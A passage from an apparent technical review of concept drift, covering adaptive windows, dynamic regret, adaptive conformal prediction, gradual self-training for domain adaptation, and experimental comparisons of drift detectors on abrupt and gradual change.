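3. If this difference is at most four times an allowance for noise, double n and repeat. Otherwise stop and train on the latest n.

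ADWIN compares averages in a similar way for a single stream of numbers. Mazzetto and Upfal's method makes the comparison across a whole family of models, which can take a lot of computation. They prove that, apart from a very slowly growing term, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best their bound allows for any window. The bound measures drift by the greatest distance from the current distribution within the window, rather than by the total movement, so small back-and-forth changes don't force the window to be short.

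The constant factor still matters, though. If the noise allowance on the sensor's ramp is one standard error, 1/√n, which is less than the proof requires, the rule stops on average at 512 readings instead of 126, and the squared error is nearly six times the minimum. The same rule handles jumps. At 100 readings after a jump of 1, it picks a window of 128 readings, 28 of which are from before the jump.

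### Dynamic regret and its two budgets

Some learners have to make a decision in every round, such as setting a price, and what matters is the total cost over all T rounds. Let f_t(x) be the cost of choice x in round t. Dynamic regret is the extra cost compared with the best choice at each moment:

Σ [f_t(x_t) − min over x of f_t(x)].

An older benchmark is the best single choice in hindsight. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) show how weak it can be in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*. In their example, the cost is x² in the first half of the rounds and x² − 2x in the second, so the best choice is first 0 and then 1. The best single choice is 0.5, and its cost is 0.25 above the minimum in every round. A learner that matches this benchmark therefore has a dynamic regret of T/4 over T rounds.

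How small dynamic regret can be depends on how much the costs change. One budget is the number of changes, S. The other is the total variation V, the sum over all rounds of the largest change in cost for any choice. V is a path length, measured in costs. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the best achievable rates are √((S + 1)T) and V^(1/3)T^(2/3). For T = 10,000 and V = 1 they come to:

| Change in costs | S | √((S + 1)T) | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) |
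|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 1 | 1 | 141 | 464 |
| 10 jumps of 0.1 | 10 | 332 | 464 |
| 100 jumps of 0.01 | 100 | 1,005 | 464 |
| A change of 0.0001 in every round | 9,999 | 10,000 | 464 |

V is the same in all four cases. For a single jump, the regret bound based on the number of changes is much lower than the one based on V. For constant small changes, the bound based on the number of changes is useless, because it allows a regret of 10,000, which means losing a full unit in every round. The two bounds are equal at about 20 changes.

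Besbes and colleagues reach the second rate by restarting a standard learner every n rounds. Each restart costs about √n while the learner finds its feet, and staleness within the blocks adds at most 2nV, for a total of

(T/n) × √n + 2nV.

Ignoring the factor of 2, the two parts balance at n = (T/V)^(2/3), which here is 464 rounds. Instead of restarting, the learner can use gradient descent with a constant step size proportional to (V/T)^(1/3). For V = 1 that is 0.046, compared with a standard 1/√T = 0.01 when nothing changes. These rates hold for convex costs and noisy gradients. If the costs also curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, as squared error does, the rate improves to √(VT).

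A wrong guess at V can increase regret substantially. If V is 10 but the learner restarts every 464 rounds, the right interval for V = 1, regret rises from on the order of 1,000 to on the order of about 4,600.

When V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret. This happens with the sensor's ramp, where even the best window leaves a squared error of 0.012 however long the stream runs. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) point out in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that under continuous change the average loss can vanish only if the change diminishes over time. When the change comes in jumps, longer and longer stable periods are enough for the average loss to vanish.

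### Learners that need not be told the shape

S and V are usually unknown in advance. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, achieve the smaller of the two rates without knowing either, for a range of problems in which the learner sees the reward only for the option it chose. Their method, MASTER, takes a learner that works in stable conditions and runs many copies of it over randomly scheduled stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds. In each round, it follows the active copy with the shortest stretch. Short copies reveal large changes quickly, and longer ones reveal small changes. MASTER runs one test for rewards much better than the copies predicted and another for rewards much worse, and it restarts if either test is triggered.

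This was an advance for jumps. Wei and Luo note that beyond the simplest problems, earlier methods with a fixed window, fixed discounting or periodic restarts only reached (S + 1)^(1/3)T^(2/3), even when S was known. For one jump in 10,000 rounds, that is 585 instead of 141. For the variation budget alone, *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) reached the V^(1/3)T^(2/3) rate without knowing V, settling a question that Besbes and colleagues had left open. The guarantee also contains a factor of d², where d is the number of quantities to choose, so setting ten prices multiplies it by 100.

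The constants missing from these rates can be very large. Gerogiannis and colleagues worked them out for MASTER. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the differences that its tests measure can't exceed 1, but in a run of 10,000 rounds the lower of the two thresholds is above 23. Both tests can go off only if the run lasts at least 1.24 billion rounds. In shorter runs, MASTER behaves much like a method that restarts at random. Its regret bound is no better than the trivial bound of T, the number of rounds, until T reaches about 4 × 10^14. At T = 10,000, the bound is about 44 million, although the regret can't exceed 10,000. In their simulations with abrupt changes, methods that restart after an alarm from a standard change detector consistently did better than MASTER.

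### Adaptive conformal inference

Some models output an interval instead of a single value. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the width of the interval as labels arrive. The interval contains every value whose strangeness score is at most a threshold q. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, describe the update, which for a target of 10% misses is

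q_{t+1} = q_t + η × (m_t − 0.1),

where m_t is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it did not. A miss raises the threshold by 0.9η and a hit lowers it by 0.1η, so the threshold holds steady when one interval in ten misses. It also means that intervals can widen nine times faster than they can narrow.

The step size η involves the same trade as the length of a window. If the scores drift upward by v per observation, the threshold can keep pace only if the miss rate stays v/η above the target. A larger step reduces this gap but makes the threshold fluctuate more when nothing is changing. If the scores are absolute errors with normal noise of standard deviation 1, the figures are approximately:

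| Step size η | Misses while scores rise by 0.001 per observation | Misses while they fall by 0.001 | Typical fluctuation of the miss rate in calm periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20% | almost none | 1 point |
| 0.06 | 11.7% | 8.3% | 2.4 points |
| 0.1 | 11% | 9% | 3 points |

The squared gap is proportional to 1/η², and the squared fluctuation grows with η. This is the window formula with n replaced by 1/η, and the best step size here is about 0.06.

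Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of data. Summing the updates shows that the total excess of misses over the target equals the threshold's net movement divided by η. As long as the threshold stays within bounds, this excess becomes negligible relative to the length of the run. But the average can hide large errors. With η = 0.01, a slow rise with 20% misses followed by an equally long fall with almost none averages out to the 10% target.

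Liang, Ren and Chen therefore add up the size of the coverage gap at each moment, so that gaps in opposite directions can't cancel. Their method, DriftOCP, works in rounds of 3, 9, 27 and so on observations, and sets the threshold for each round from the scores in the previous one. During a round, a detector checks every stretch of observations up to the present for too many or too few misses. After an alarm, the rounds start again at 3. The total gap is of order √((S + 1)T) for jumps and √T + K^(1/3)T^(2/3) for smooth drift, where K is the path length of the score distribution. They prove that no method of this kind can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, so a method built on alarms can achieve the optimal rate for gradual drift too.

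The constants limit practical use here too. With the alarm thresholds in the proof and a 10% target, the first alarm can't come before about observation 17,000, even if every interval misses. Raising an alarm in a shorter stream would require lower thresholds, which the theorem doesn't cover.

A second version of the method also trains the model on the stream. It trains on all past data, including data from before a shift, but calibrates the intervals only on the latest completed round. Parts of the same system can therefore keep different amounts of history.

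### Continuous or triggered adaptation

The sensor allows a direct comparison. One learner always averages the last 126 readings. The other averages everything since its last reset and resets at each alarm from the ideal detector, after 14 readings for the jump and 346 for the ramp. These are the total squared errors over 10,000 readings:

| Learner | One jump of 1, then calm | Steady ramp of 0.001 |
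|---|---|---|
| Continuous: window of 126 readings | 121 | 119 |
| Triggered: reset at each alarm | 24 | 285 |

Tuning the window's length would hardly reduce its total after a jump, because even the best fixed length, 173 readings, gives 115. False alarms would narrow the triggered learner's advantage, since each one adds at most about 8 to its total. On the ramp, the comparison overstates the triggered learner's performance because it assumes that the detector works just as well after each reset, when there is no stable period from which to learn a new baseline.

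Read (2018), in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series*, argues for continuous adaptation. Detectors that track errors signal drift only after the model has already made many mistakes. Resetting the model then removes outdated knowledge but leaves it trained on little data, so its predictions become noisier. Long-lasting drift causes repeated resets, and developers compensate with ever larger ensembles of models. Even after an abrupt shift, the old and new tasks usually have something in common, and a model that updates by gradient descent can carry that over, provided its step size does not shrink toward zero as it does in ordinary training.

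Read's experiments moderately support this. On a synthetic stream whose decision boundary rotated throughout, gradient descent was 95.1% accurate. A forest of 100 decision trees with ADWIN detectors reached 93.6% and could take ten times as long or more to run. But a nearest-neighbour method that adjusts its own memory did best, at 96.0%. On two real datasets, the forest beat gradient descent by 0.3 and 1.3 points. The methods also use different kinds of models, so the differences can't be attributed to the style of adaptation alone.

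Read also argues that drift makes observations dependent on one another. This is compatible with the theorems above, although most of them assume independence. Read treats the current distribution as random, so yesterday's data carry information about today's. The theorems take the sequence of distributions as given, so the observations can still be independent.

If drift is a time series, a learner might be able to forecast it. On the sensor's ramp, a straight line fitted to the last 1,000 readings estimates the current mean with a squared error of about 0.004, a third of the best average's error. But after a jump, the same line overshoots the new mean by up to a third of the jump. Mixture drift poses a different problem because the share of new data changes steadily. In the earlier shop example, a learner that tracked a single typical value would at some point estimate €75, an amount hardly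 any customer spends. Read leaves a detailed treatment of mixture drift to future work.

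## Adapting without labels when the change comes in small steps

The learners in the previous section all need labels. Self-training doesn't, but it can fail after a large shift. If the same shift comes in small steps and the model retrains at each one, it may never label a batch badly.

### Gradual self-training

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analysed an algorithm built on this idea. It needs a model trained on labelled data (the source), plus a series of unlabelled batches in order of arrival, ending with the target.

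1. Label every example in the next batch with the current model.
2. Train a new model on these labels as if they were correct. Use regularisation, which keeps the model's weights small and so pushes its decision boundary away from the data.
3. Replace the old model with the new one and move on to the next batch.

In their experiments they also dropped the 10% of examples in each batch about which the model was least confident.

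A small example shows why the intermediate batches matter. Each class is a single point that moves in a plane:

| Batch | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Middle | (1, 1/3) | (−1, −1/3) |
| Target | (1, −1/3) | (−1, 1/3) |

Suppose the source model predicts class A whenever the second coordinate is positive. This works on the source but gets everything wrong on the target. Self-training directly on the target doesn't help, because a new model can fit the source model's wrong labels perfectly. But the source model's labels are still right on the middle batch. The second coordinate separates the classes by a smaller margin there, so a regularised model trained on those labels has to rely mainly on the first coordinate. That model also classifies the target correctly.

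### How small a step has to be

The main theorem covers linear classifiers and two classes whose frequencies stay the same. Let γ be the margin, the distance that the regularised model tries to keep between its boundary and the data. Let ρ be the farthest that any example has to move, within its own class, to turn one batch into the next. The step is small enough if ρ < γ. The loss L counts a misclassified example as 1 and a correct one inside the margin as a fraction. With high probability, one round of self-training then gives

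L_new ≤ 2/(1 − ρ/γ) × L_old + α* + C/√n,

where n is the number of examples in the new batch and α* is the lowest loss that any classifier of this kind could reach on it. C depends on the spread of the data, the margin and the required confidence.

The first term comes from counting wrong labels. A step of ρ can move an example across the boundary only if the example was already within ρ of the boundary. Each such example had a loss of at least 1 − ρ/γ, so their share is at most L_old/(1 − ρ/γ). The factor of 2 appears because wrong labels add error twice, first when the new model trains on them and again when its performance on those labels is used in place of its performance on the true ones.

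These factors multiply with each step. If each step is half the margin, the factor is 4, and five steps can multiply the loss by 1,024. Even if the steps are tiny, the factor is still 2, and ten steps can multiply the loss by the same amount. The guarantee is therefore useless after a few steps unless the source model is almost perfect.

Kumar and colleagues show that such growth can happen. In their construction, a group of examples moves up to the model's decision boundary and then crosses it. The model labels these examples wrongly, and training on those labels doesn't correct it. The next group is about as large as all the errors so far, so the loss roughly doubles every two steps. Even if the data don't change, T rounds of self-training can multiply the loss by T + 1. Over long streams, such errors can eventually make the model collapse.

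Gradual self-training does better if each class forms a round, normally distributed cloud. With unlimited unlabelled data, a good starting model and small enough steps, it then finds the best possible classifier at every step.

Self-training needs regularisation however much data there is. A model's predictions always match the labels it generates, so without regularisation, training can lower the loss just by scaling up the weights, without changing any predicted label. Training on the model's probabilities instead of definite labels has a similar flaw, because the old model already reproduces those probabilities exactly.

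### Portraits and rotating digits

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Portraits, a dataset of photographs of American high-school seniors, with the task of predicting gender. (The Yearbook benchmark uses the same photographs.) The first 2,000 images, from 1905 to 1935, were the source data, the next 14,000 were the intermediate data, and 2,000 from 1969 to 1973 were the target. A small neural network was 98% accurate on new images from the source years but only 75% accurate on the target.

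The second test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, rotated by 0 to 5 degrees in the source and by 55 to 60 degrees in the target. Each image appeared at only one angle, so the model could not follow a single digit as it turned. The third dataset was synthetic, with two normally distributed classes that moved over time. These are the accuracies on the target:

| Method | Portraits | Rotating digits | Synthetic |
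|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, unchanged | 75.3% | 31.9% | 47.7% |
| Self-training on the target only | 76.9% | 33.0% | 49.6% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data, pooled | 78.9% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Gradual self-training | 83.8% | 87.9% | 98.8% |

The most informative comparison is with pooling, in the third row, which uses the same intermediate images but ignores their order. On the rotating digits, the order accounts for almost the whole gain. The improvement is much smaller on Portraits, the only one of the three datasets with natural drift, where gradual self-training recovered a little over a third of the accuracy that the source model had lost.

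To test regularisation, they started from the same unregularised source model and switched regularisation on or off during self-training. On Portraits, accuracy was 82.6% with regularisation and 76.5% without it. On the rotating digits, it was 83.8% and 45.8%. The paper's introduction gives higher figures for regularised self-training, 84% and 88%, which come from runs with a regularised source model. Using probabilities as labels also lowered accuracy, to 80.1% on Portraits and 44.1% on the digits. More data did not close the gap. In a variant with 20,000 images, regularised self-training reached 87% and unregularised self-training 55%.

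### Why mixture drift defeats the method

Whether a step counts as small depends on how distance is measured. If a distribution is pictured as a heap of sand, Wasserstein distance measures how far the sand must travel, at minimum, to form another heap. Of its several versions, W₁ is the average distance a grain travels, and W∞, which the margin condition uses, is the farthest any single grain travels.

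Take the earlier shop, where the typical purchase rises from €50 to €100, and suppose that every customer spends exactly the typical amount. The change can take 20 equal steps in two ways:

| Each of 20 steps | Total variation | Average move, W₁ | Farthest move, W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental drift: everybody spends €2.50 more | 1 | €2.50 | €2.50 |
| Mixture drift: 5% of customers switch from €50 to €100 | 0.05 | €2.50 | €50 |

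Mixture drift is the gentler of the two when measured by total variation, but each of its steps is as large as the whole change when measured by W∞, however many steps there are.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with the digits by keeping the source and target but replacing the intermediate rotations with mixtures of nearly upright and strongly rotated images. In the first of 20 batches, 5% of the images were rotated by 55 to 60 degrees and the rest by 0 to 5 degrees, and the strongly rotated share grew by 5 percentage points per batch. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy on the target, against 33.0% for direct self-training and 87.9% with real intermediate angles. From the first batch on, the model labels the upright digits well and the rotated ones badly, and no batch contains digits at intermediate angles, such as 20 or 30 degrees, to connect the two groups.

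Before relying on gradual self-training, an engineer would need to check whether the newest data contain a group of examples far from all earlier data.

### How many steps are best

He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with one that adds errors instead of multiplying them. Their analysis covers more loss functions and any Wasserstein distance from W₁ upward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error on the target is at most

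ε₀ + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT),

where ε₀ is the source model's error, T the number of steps, Δ the average distance between consecutive batches and n the number of examples in each. TΔ is the path length. The third term is the error from fitting a new model to a finite batch at every step, and the last shrinks as the total amount of data grows.

This is consistent with the case in which the loss doubles. The number of examples that move also doubles in that case, so the path length grows as fast as the error.

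The bound explains why errors need not grow uncontrollably, but not why gradual self-training works better than leaving the model unchanged. By the first lemma in the same paper, the unchanged source model's extra error is at most a multiple of the direct distance between source and target, and every path between them is at least as long as that distance. The bound also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of drift when the distance is W₁; in the shop example, both paths are €50 long.

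He et al. also use the bound to explain why a moderate number of steps had worked best in earlier experiments. Extra steps accumulate errors through T/√n, but they also bring in more data. With constants and logarithms left out, the benefit of more data is too small to matter. For a path of fixed length, the sum of the last two terms is smallest at T = 0.63, which in practice means a single step. More steps become worthwhile when the size of each one is limited. The best T is then roughly the direct distance divided by the largest average step allowed.

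The margin condition, unlike the additive bound, limits how large a batch can be. If incremental drift moves the data by v per observation, consecutive batches of n examples are about nv apart, so nv has to stay below γ. Within that limit, larger batches are better, because splitting a fixed amount of data into twice as many batches halves the size of each and makes the term T/√n about 2.8 times as large.

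### Inventing the missing steps

Often there is no intermediate data, either because nobody collected it or because the change was a jump. He and colleagues therefore proposed GOAT, which constructs it:

1. Convert the source and target images into features, using the first layers of the neural network.
2. Pair source examples with target examples so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible.
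3. Place artificial examples at equal intervals on the straight line between partners.
4. Run gradual self-training through the artificial batches to the target.

Working with features matters because interpolating between two images in pixel space only overlays them. The midpoint between an upright 4 and a rotated 4 shows two faint 4s rather than a single 4 rotated halfway.

In their tests, they compared gradual self-training with and without artificial batches. The table gives the best result for one to four artificial batches per gap, which flatters GOAT slightly because the choice uses the target's labels:

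| Dataset | No real intermediate data: without GOAT | With GOAT | Four real intermediate batches: without GOAT | With GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 45 degrees | 50.3% | 48.5% | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Digits with brighter pixels | 40.5% | 79.1% | 77.4% | 91.8% |
| Portraits | 73.3% | 74.2% | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| Forest cover, sorted by distance to water | 63.0% | 66.5% | 67.7% | 69.7% |

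The left half of the table covers a setting that resembles a jump. There, GOAT nearly doubled the accuracy on the brightened digits, where the true change is linear and interpolation can follow it. On the rotated digits it did slightly worse than plain self-training, and on Portraits the gain was within the margin of error. When given four real batches, GOAT added 11 points on the rotated digits, so it is evidently better at filling short gaps than long ones.

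The pairing is essential too. When He and colleagues paired examples at random, the artificial data brought hardly any benefit. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) applies the idea to transfer between structures. It likewise distinguishes observed from constructed intermediate data, and notes that the path gets longer when the chain leaves the best route.

Newer methods invent better steps. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*, train a network to move source examples toward the target in several short stages. They compared it with earlier methods, including GOAT and *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025), a variant of gradual self-training that adjusts the weights in its training loss as it proceeds:

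| Method | Portraits | Digits at 45 degrees | Digits at 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, unchanged | 71.2% | 58.4% | 36.8% |
| GOAT | 74.9% | 65.0% | 37.2% |
| Dynamic weighting | 84.3% | 60.3% | 43.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 86.4% | 72.1% | 51.0% |

On Portraits, the new method did slightly better than the original gradual self-training did with real intermediate photographs. At a 60-degree rotation, it gained 14 points, whereas the 2020 experiment gained 56 using real intermediate rotations. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different features, but the gap is large.

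Chen and colleagues also ran experiments on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, including clip art and product photos. The change between styles is abrupt, since no natural series of images connects a photo to a drawing. The artificial steps raised average accuracy from 73.1% to 73.5% when added to the strongest existing method, and from 65.7% to 71.0% when added to a weaker one. Good features can apparently provide much of the same benefit.

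Real intermediate data still help the latest methods. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, learn a continuous motion that carries the features of one batch into the next, while a second training term keeps the source examples' labels recognisable along the way. They varied the number of real intermediate batches and then shuffled them:

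| Dataset | None | One | Two | Six | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 80.9% | 83.2% | 85.1% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotated digits | 92.6% | 95.1% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| Forest cover | 71.6% | 69.2% | 74.7% | 76.1% | 70.5% |

Shuffling the batches removed nearly all of their benefit, which agrees with the poor results of pooling in 2020. A single intermediate batch of rotated digits helped most when it lay near the midpoint. Skipping early steps did more damage than skipping late ones, presumably because early errors carry forward.

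The 92.6% that Huang and colleagues report for rotated digits without any intermediate data is hard to reconcile with the 51.0% that Chen and colleagues report as the best result at 60 degrees. Part of the difference may be that Huang and colleagues adapt the feature extractor, while Chen and colleagues worked with fixed features. It is safer to compare results within each study than between the two.

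Invented steps can repair a real jump only if the shortest route between the old and new data is the right one. In the example with two moving points, the closest pairing matches each point with its own class, and a single artificial step recreates the middle batch exactly. But if two small clusters, one for each class, sit on opposite sides of a circle, a clockwise rotation by 60 degrees and an anticlockwise rotation by 120 degrees leave the same unlabelled points with the classes swapped. GOAT would follow the shorter rotation, so if the longer one had happened, it would label every example wrongly.

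Better interpolation cannot fix this, because the two cases look identical without labels. Both 2026 methods assume that examples keep their class along the path, and Huang and colleagues warn that theirs may fail when intermediate data are missing or contain abrupt changes in meaning. Real intermediate batches would show which way the clusters had turned. An abrupt shift leaves no such batches, but in this example one labelled target point would distinguish the two cases.

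## Experiments that compare drift detectors on abrupt and gradual change

The delays derived in detection theory apply to ideal conditions, so researchers also test detectors on streams where they know when the change happened. Cerqueira and colleagues made the most direct comparison of abrupt and gradual change. They ran 14 detectors on real data and created an abrupt and a gradual version of every change.

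### The same change at two speeds

Real datasets rarely come with a record of when they drifted. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore took seven of them, including electricity prices, weather records and gas-sensor readings, and inserted the changes themselves. Each trial has four steps:

1. Shuffle the dataset, which spreads any drift it already contains evenly over the stream.
2. Pick a random starting point between 50% and 80% of the way through.
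3. Apply a change from that point on. In the abrupt version, it affects every later observation. In the gradual version, it affects each observation with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the drift width, which is 500 to 2,500 observations depending on the dataset.
4. Let a classifier predict each observation, pass the result to the detector, and then train the classifier on the true label.

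They ran 50 trials for each dataset and change. The gradual versions are therefore mixture drift. There were four kinds of change:

- **Class swap:** one class takes on the label of another, while the inputs stay the same.
- **Class prior:** some observations of one class disappear at random, so the class becomes rarer.
- **Feature permutation:** the input columns trade places, so that a temperature might appear where the model expects a wind speed.
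- **Feature filtering:** observations disappear if a chosen feature is above its earlier median.

The classifier was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. To choose a detector's settings for one dataset, Cerqueira and colleagues tried 30 random combinations on the other six datasets and kept the best. This prevents tuning on the test data from inflating a detector's results.

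### How the ranking changed

The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of alarms that fall within an accepted period after the change begins, and recall is the share of changes that the detector catches. Cerqueira and colleagues ranked the detectors by F1 on each dataset, from 1 (best) to 14, then averaged the ranks over the seven datasets.

Six detectors show how much the order depended on the speed of the change:

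- GMA (geometric moving average) applies an exponentially weighted average to the model's errors.
- RDDM is a version of DDM that regularly discards old observations and recalculates its baseline.
- HDDM_A compares plain averages of the errors, with a tolerance similar to ADWIN's.
- ADWIN is the adaptive window described earlier.
- SEED is a relative of ADWIN that groups observations into blocks and merges similar neighbouring blocks.
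- STEPD compares the model's accuracy on its latest predictions with its accuracy on earlier ones.

| Detector and change | Average rank, abrupt | Average rank, gradual | Recall, abrupt | Recall, gradual | Precision, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMA, feature filtering | 9.0 | 3.9 | 97% | 100% | 7% |
| RDDM, class swap | 9.1 | 5.3 | 29% | 100% | 8% |
| HDDM_A, class swap | 5.4 | 10.5 | 45% | 11% | 5% |
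| ADWIN, feature permutation | 7.6 | 11.2 | 55% | 10% | 3% |
| SEED, class swap | 1.1 | 1.9 | 58% | 59% | 23% |
| STEPD, class swap | 2.4 | 2.0 | 58% | 54% | 23% |

GMA had the best average rank on gradual feature filtering, although its F1 was only slightly higher than on the abrupt version, rising from 0.10 to about 0.13, judging by its precision and recall on the gradual version. It moved up the ranking mainly because other detectors did worse. STEPD's F1, for example, fell from 0.26 on the abrupt version to about 0.14 on the gradual one.

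GMA's perfect recall is also less impressive than it looks. If a timer raised alarms at regular intervals without using the data, about 11% of them would count as correct under gradual drift, given the lengths of the streams and of the accepted periods. Under feature filtering, which removes many observations, the figure would be about 8%. The share of correct alarms was no higher for GMA or RDDM. Cerqueira and colleagues warn that GMA's frequent alarms would lead to excessive retraining.

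The paper doesn't explain why RDDM's recall rose from 29% to 100%. The period in which an alarm counts as a correct detection includes the whole transition, so it is twice as long for gradual drift as for abrupt drift. This may have raised recall by giving a greater advantage to settings that produce frequent alarms.

The drops for HDDM_A and ADWIN are easier to interpret, because both missed most of the gradual changes. HDDM_W, a related method that gives recent errors more weight, caught 81% of the gradual class swaps, compared with 11% for HDDM_A. However, only 9% of HDDM_W's alarms were correct, so it may have caught more swaps because it raised more alarms, rather than because of the weighting.

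SEED and STEPD were the most consistent, and Cerqueira and colleagues recommend them when the type of drift is unknown. They did worst on gradual feature filtering, where STEPD came fourth and SEED sixth. Even on gradual class swaps, more than three quarters of their alarms were false. Much of STEPD's success came from tuning, which didn't help SEED, so SEED is probably the safer choice with default settings.

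### Were gradual changes harder to detect?

On the real datasets, most detectors had a lower median F1 under gradual drift, even though the accepted period was twice as long. The actual disadvantage is therefore probably larger than the difference in scores.

Cerqueira and colleagues also ran 12 of the detectors on three standard artificial streams, with the opposite result. Scores were higher for gradual drift than for abrupt drift in 32 of the 36 comparisons, equal in three and lower in one. On the SEA stream, for instance, ADWIN's F1 was 0.04 for abrupt changes and 0.54 for gradual ones. The longer accepted period for gradual drift may account for some of this, but the reversal means that gradual drift is not always harder to detect, even within one study.

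The classifier in this experiment also kept learning from every labelled observation, so it could partly adjust to a gradual change as it happened. That makes the rise in errors smaller and shorter, and so harder for a detector that monitors errors to pick up. This is consistent with the theory in the earlier section, in which changes whose effects fade are hard to detect.

In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) trained each classifier once and never updated it, so any increase in errors lasted until the end of the stream. They compared five detectors that track errors with three that compare input distributions, and varied the width of the gradual changes from 500 to 20,000 observations. This design suits a model that stays frozen between releases, unlike the 2026 design, which suits one that learns continuously. A detector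 that works for a frozen model may fail on one that keeps learning.

Cerqueira and colleagues tested five classifiers on class swaps in the electricity data. They concluded that the order of the detectors stayed largely the same across classifiers, which is true for SEED and STEPD but not for the Page-Hinkley test. Its F1 was 0.78 with a boosted ensemble, close to the best score of 0.82, but between 0.00 and 0.06 with the other four classifiers. This is a good reason to test an error-based detector together with the model it will monitor.

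The 2022 study also found that class imbalance limits drift detectors, a problem that has little to do with the speed of drift. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues tested imbalanced data only up to a class ratio of one to two, because the detectors could not identify any drift at higher ratios. Many practical problems, such as fraud detection, are far more imbalanced.

### Detecting changes with and without labels

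One of the 14 entries allows a clean test of how much labels help. ABCD, the adaptive Bernstein change detector, learns to compress a stream of data and raises an alarm when the compression starts losing more information than usual. Cerqueira and colleagues ran it once on the classifier's errors, which requires labels, and once on the inputs alone. These are the shares of changes it caught:

| Change | Errors, abrupt | Errors, gradual | Inputs, abrupt | Inputs, gradual |
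|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature permutation | 70% | 50% | 96% | 76% |
| Class swap | 37% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Class prior | 17% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Feature filtering | 14% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

On feature permutation, the version without labels was better for both abrupt and gradual change. Its F1 on abrupt permutations was 0.98, the highest score in the study. Rearranged columns are visible in nearly every changed observation, and the detector doesn't need the classifier to make mistakes first.

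Its complete failure on class swaps was unavoidable, because the inputs stay exactly the same. Cerqueira and colleagues give the same reason for its failure on class priors, but this is less convincing because when a class becomes rarer, so do its typical inputs, which changes the input distribution. Filtering also changes that distribution, by removing the upper half of one feature's values. These changes were probably too small for the detector to pick out, particularly in datasets with many features (the gas-sensor data have 128).

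STUDD, the other method that needs no labels for monitoring, trains a second model to imitate the first and monitors how accurately it continues to do so. STUDD caught 41% of gradual class swaps, but its precision was only 6%. The timer would have done better, so these catches are weak evidence that STUDD detected anything.

Feature filtering was hard to detect even with labels. Among the detectors that track errors, STEPD had the highest F1 on the abrupt version, at 0.26. Removing half the range of a randomly chosen feature may not make the classifier less accurate, and then its errors show no sign of the change. A low score here partly reflects missed changes that were harmless, and an organisation might not want alerts about those.

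### Judging a detector by the model it updates

In their June 2026 comparison of 15 methods, Khan and Sadaoui retrained a model after each alarm and scored the model instead of the alarms. They used AUC, the probability that the model rates a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Their six artificial streams each contain 40,000 observations and three changes, which are either abrupt or spread over 1,000 observations. These are the average scores with a Hoeffding tree as the model:

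| Method | Abrupt | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| FTDD, which compares recent and earlier errors with Fisher's exact test | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Four other detectors based on control charts | 0.58–0.63 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Six detectors based on windows | 0.60–0.61 | 0.59–0.60 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.94 | 0.94 |

FTDD had a clear lead on abrupt changes and none on gradual ones. The transitions take up only 3,000 of the 40,000 observations, so poor predictions during them can't explain the whole fall. FTDD probably missed some of the gradual changes altogether, leaving an outdated model in place for long periods.

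The near-ties among the other detectors are little guide to their quality, because on two of the three types of stream nearly all of them left the model with an AUC of around 0.5, close to guessing, whatever the speed of the change. The results also give little support to Khan and Sadaoui's advice to use EDDM for gradual changes and DDM for sudden ones. EDDM scored 0.60 on gradual drift, level with EWMA and at most 0.02 ahead of the others in its group, and DDM was not among the 15 methods.

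The adaptive random forest did equally well at both speeds. Each of its trees has its own drift detector, and the forest trains new trees in the background to replace outdated ones. Its success suggests that what happens after an alarm matters more than which test raises it, and is not evidence against using detectors. The forest lost its lead on real data, averaging 0.73 across an electricity dataset and a network-intrusion dataset, while most of the single detectors led to averages of 0.76 or 0.77.

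### Time order, partial changes and incremental drift

Because Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled their data, they knew exactly where each change began, but shuffling also removed daily cycles, seasons and runs of similar observations. These patterns can cause false alarms, so a detector tuned on shuffled data would probably raise more false alarms on the same data in their original order.

Each stream also contained only one change, and a class swap affected only one class. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, the swap alters a tenth of the labels, or a twentieth halfway through a gradual change. Aguiar and Cano (2024), in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, treat the breadth of a change as a separate dimension of difficulty. They built 2,760 test streams that differ in how many classes drift and in whether all or only part of a class changes. A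 narrow abrupt change can produce as few changed observations at first as a broad gradual one, so a fair comparison of abrupt and gradual drift has to keep the breadth the same.

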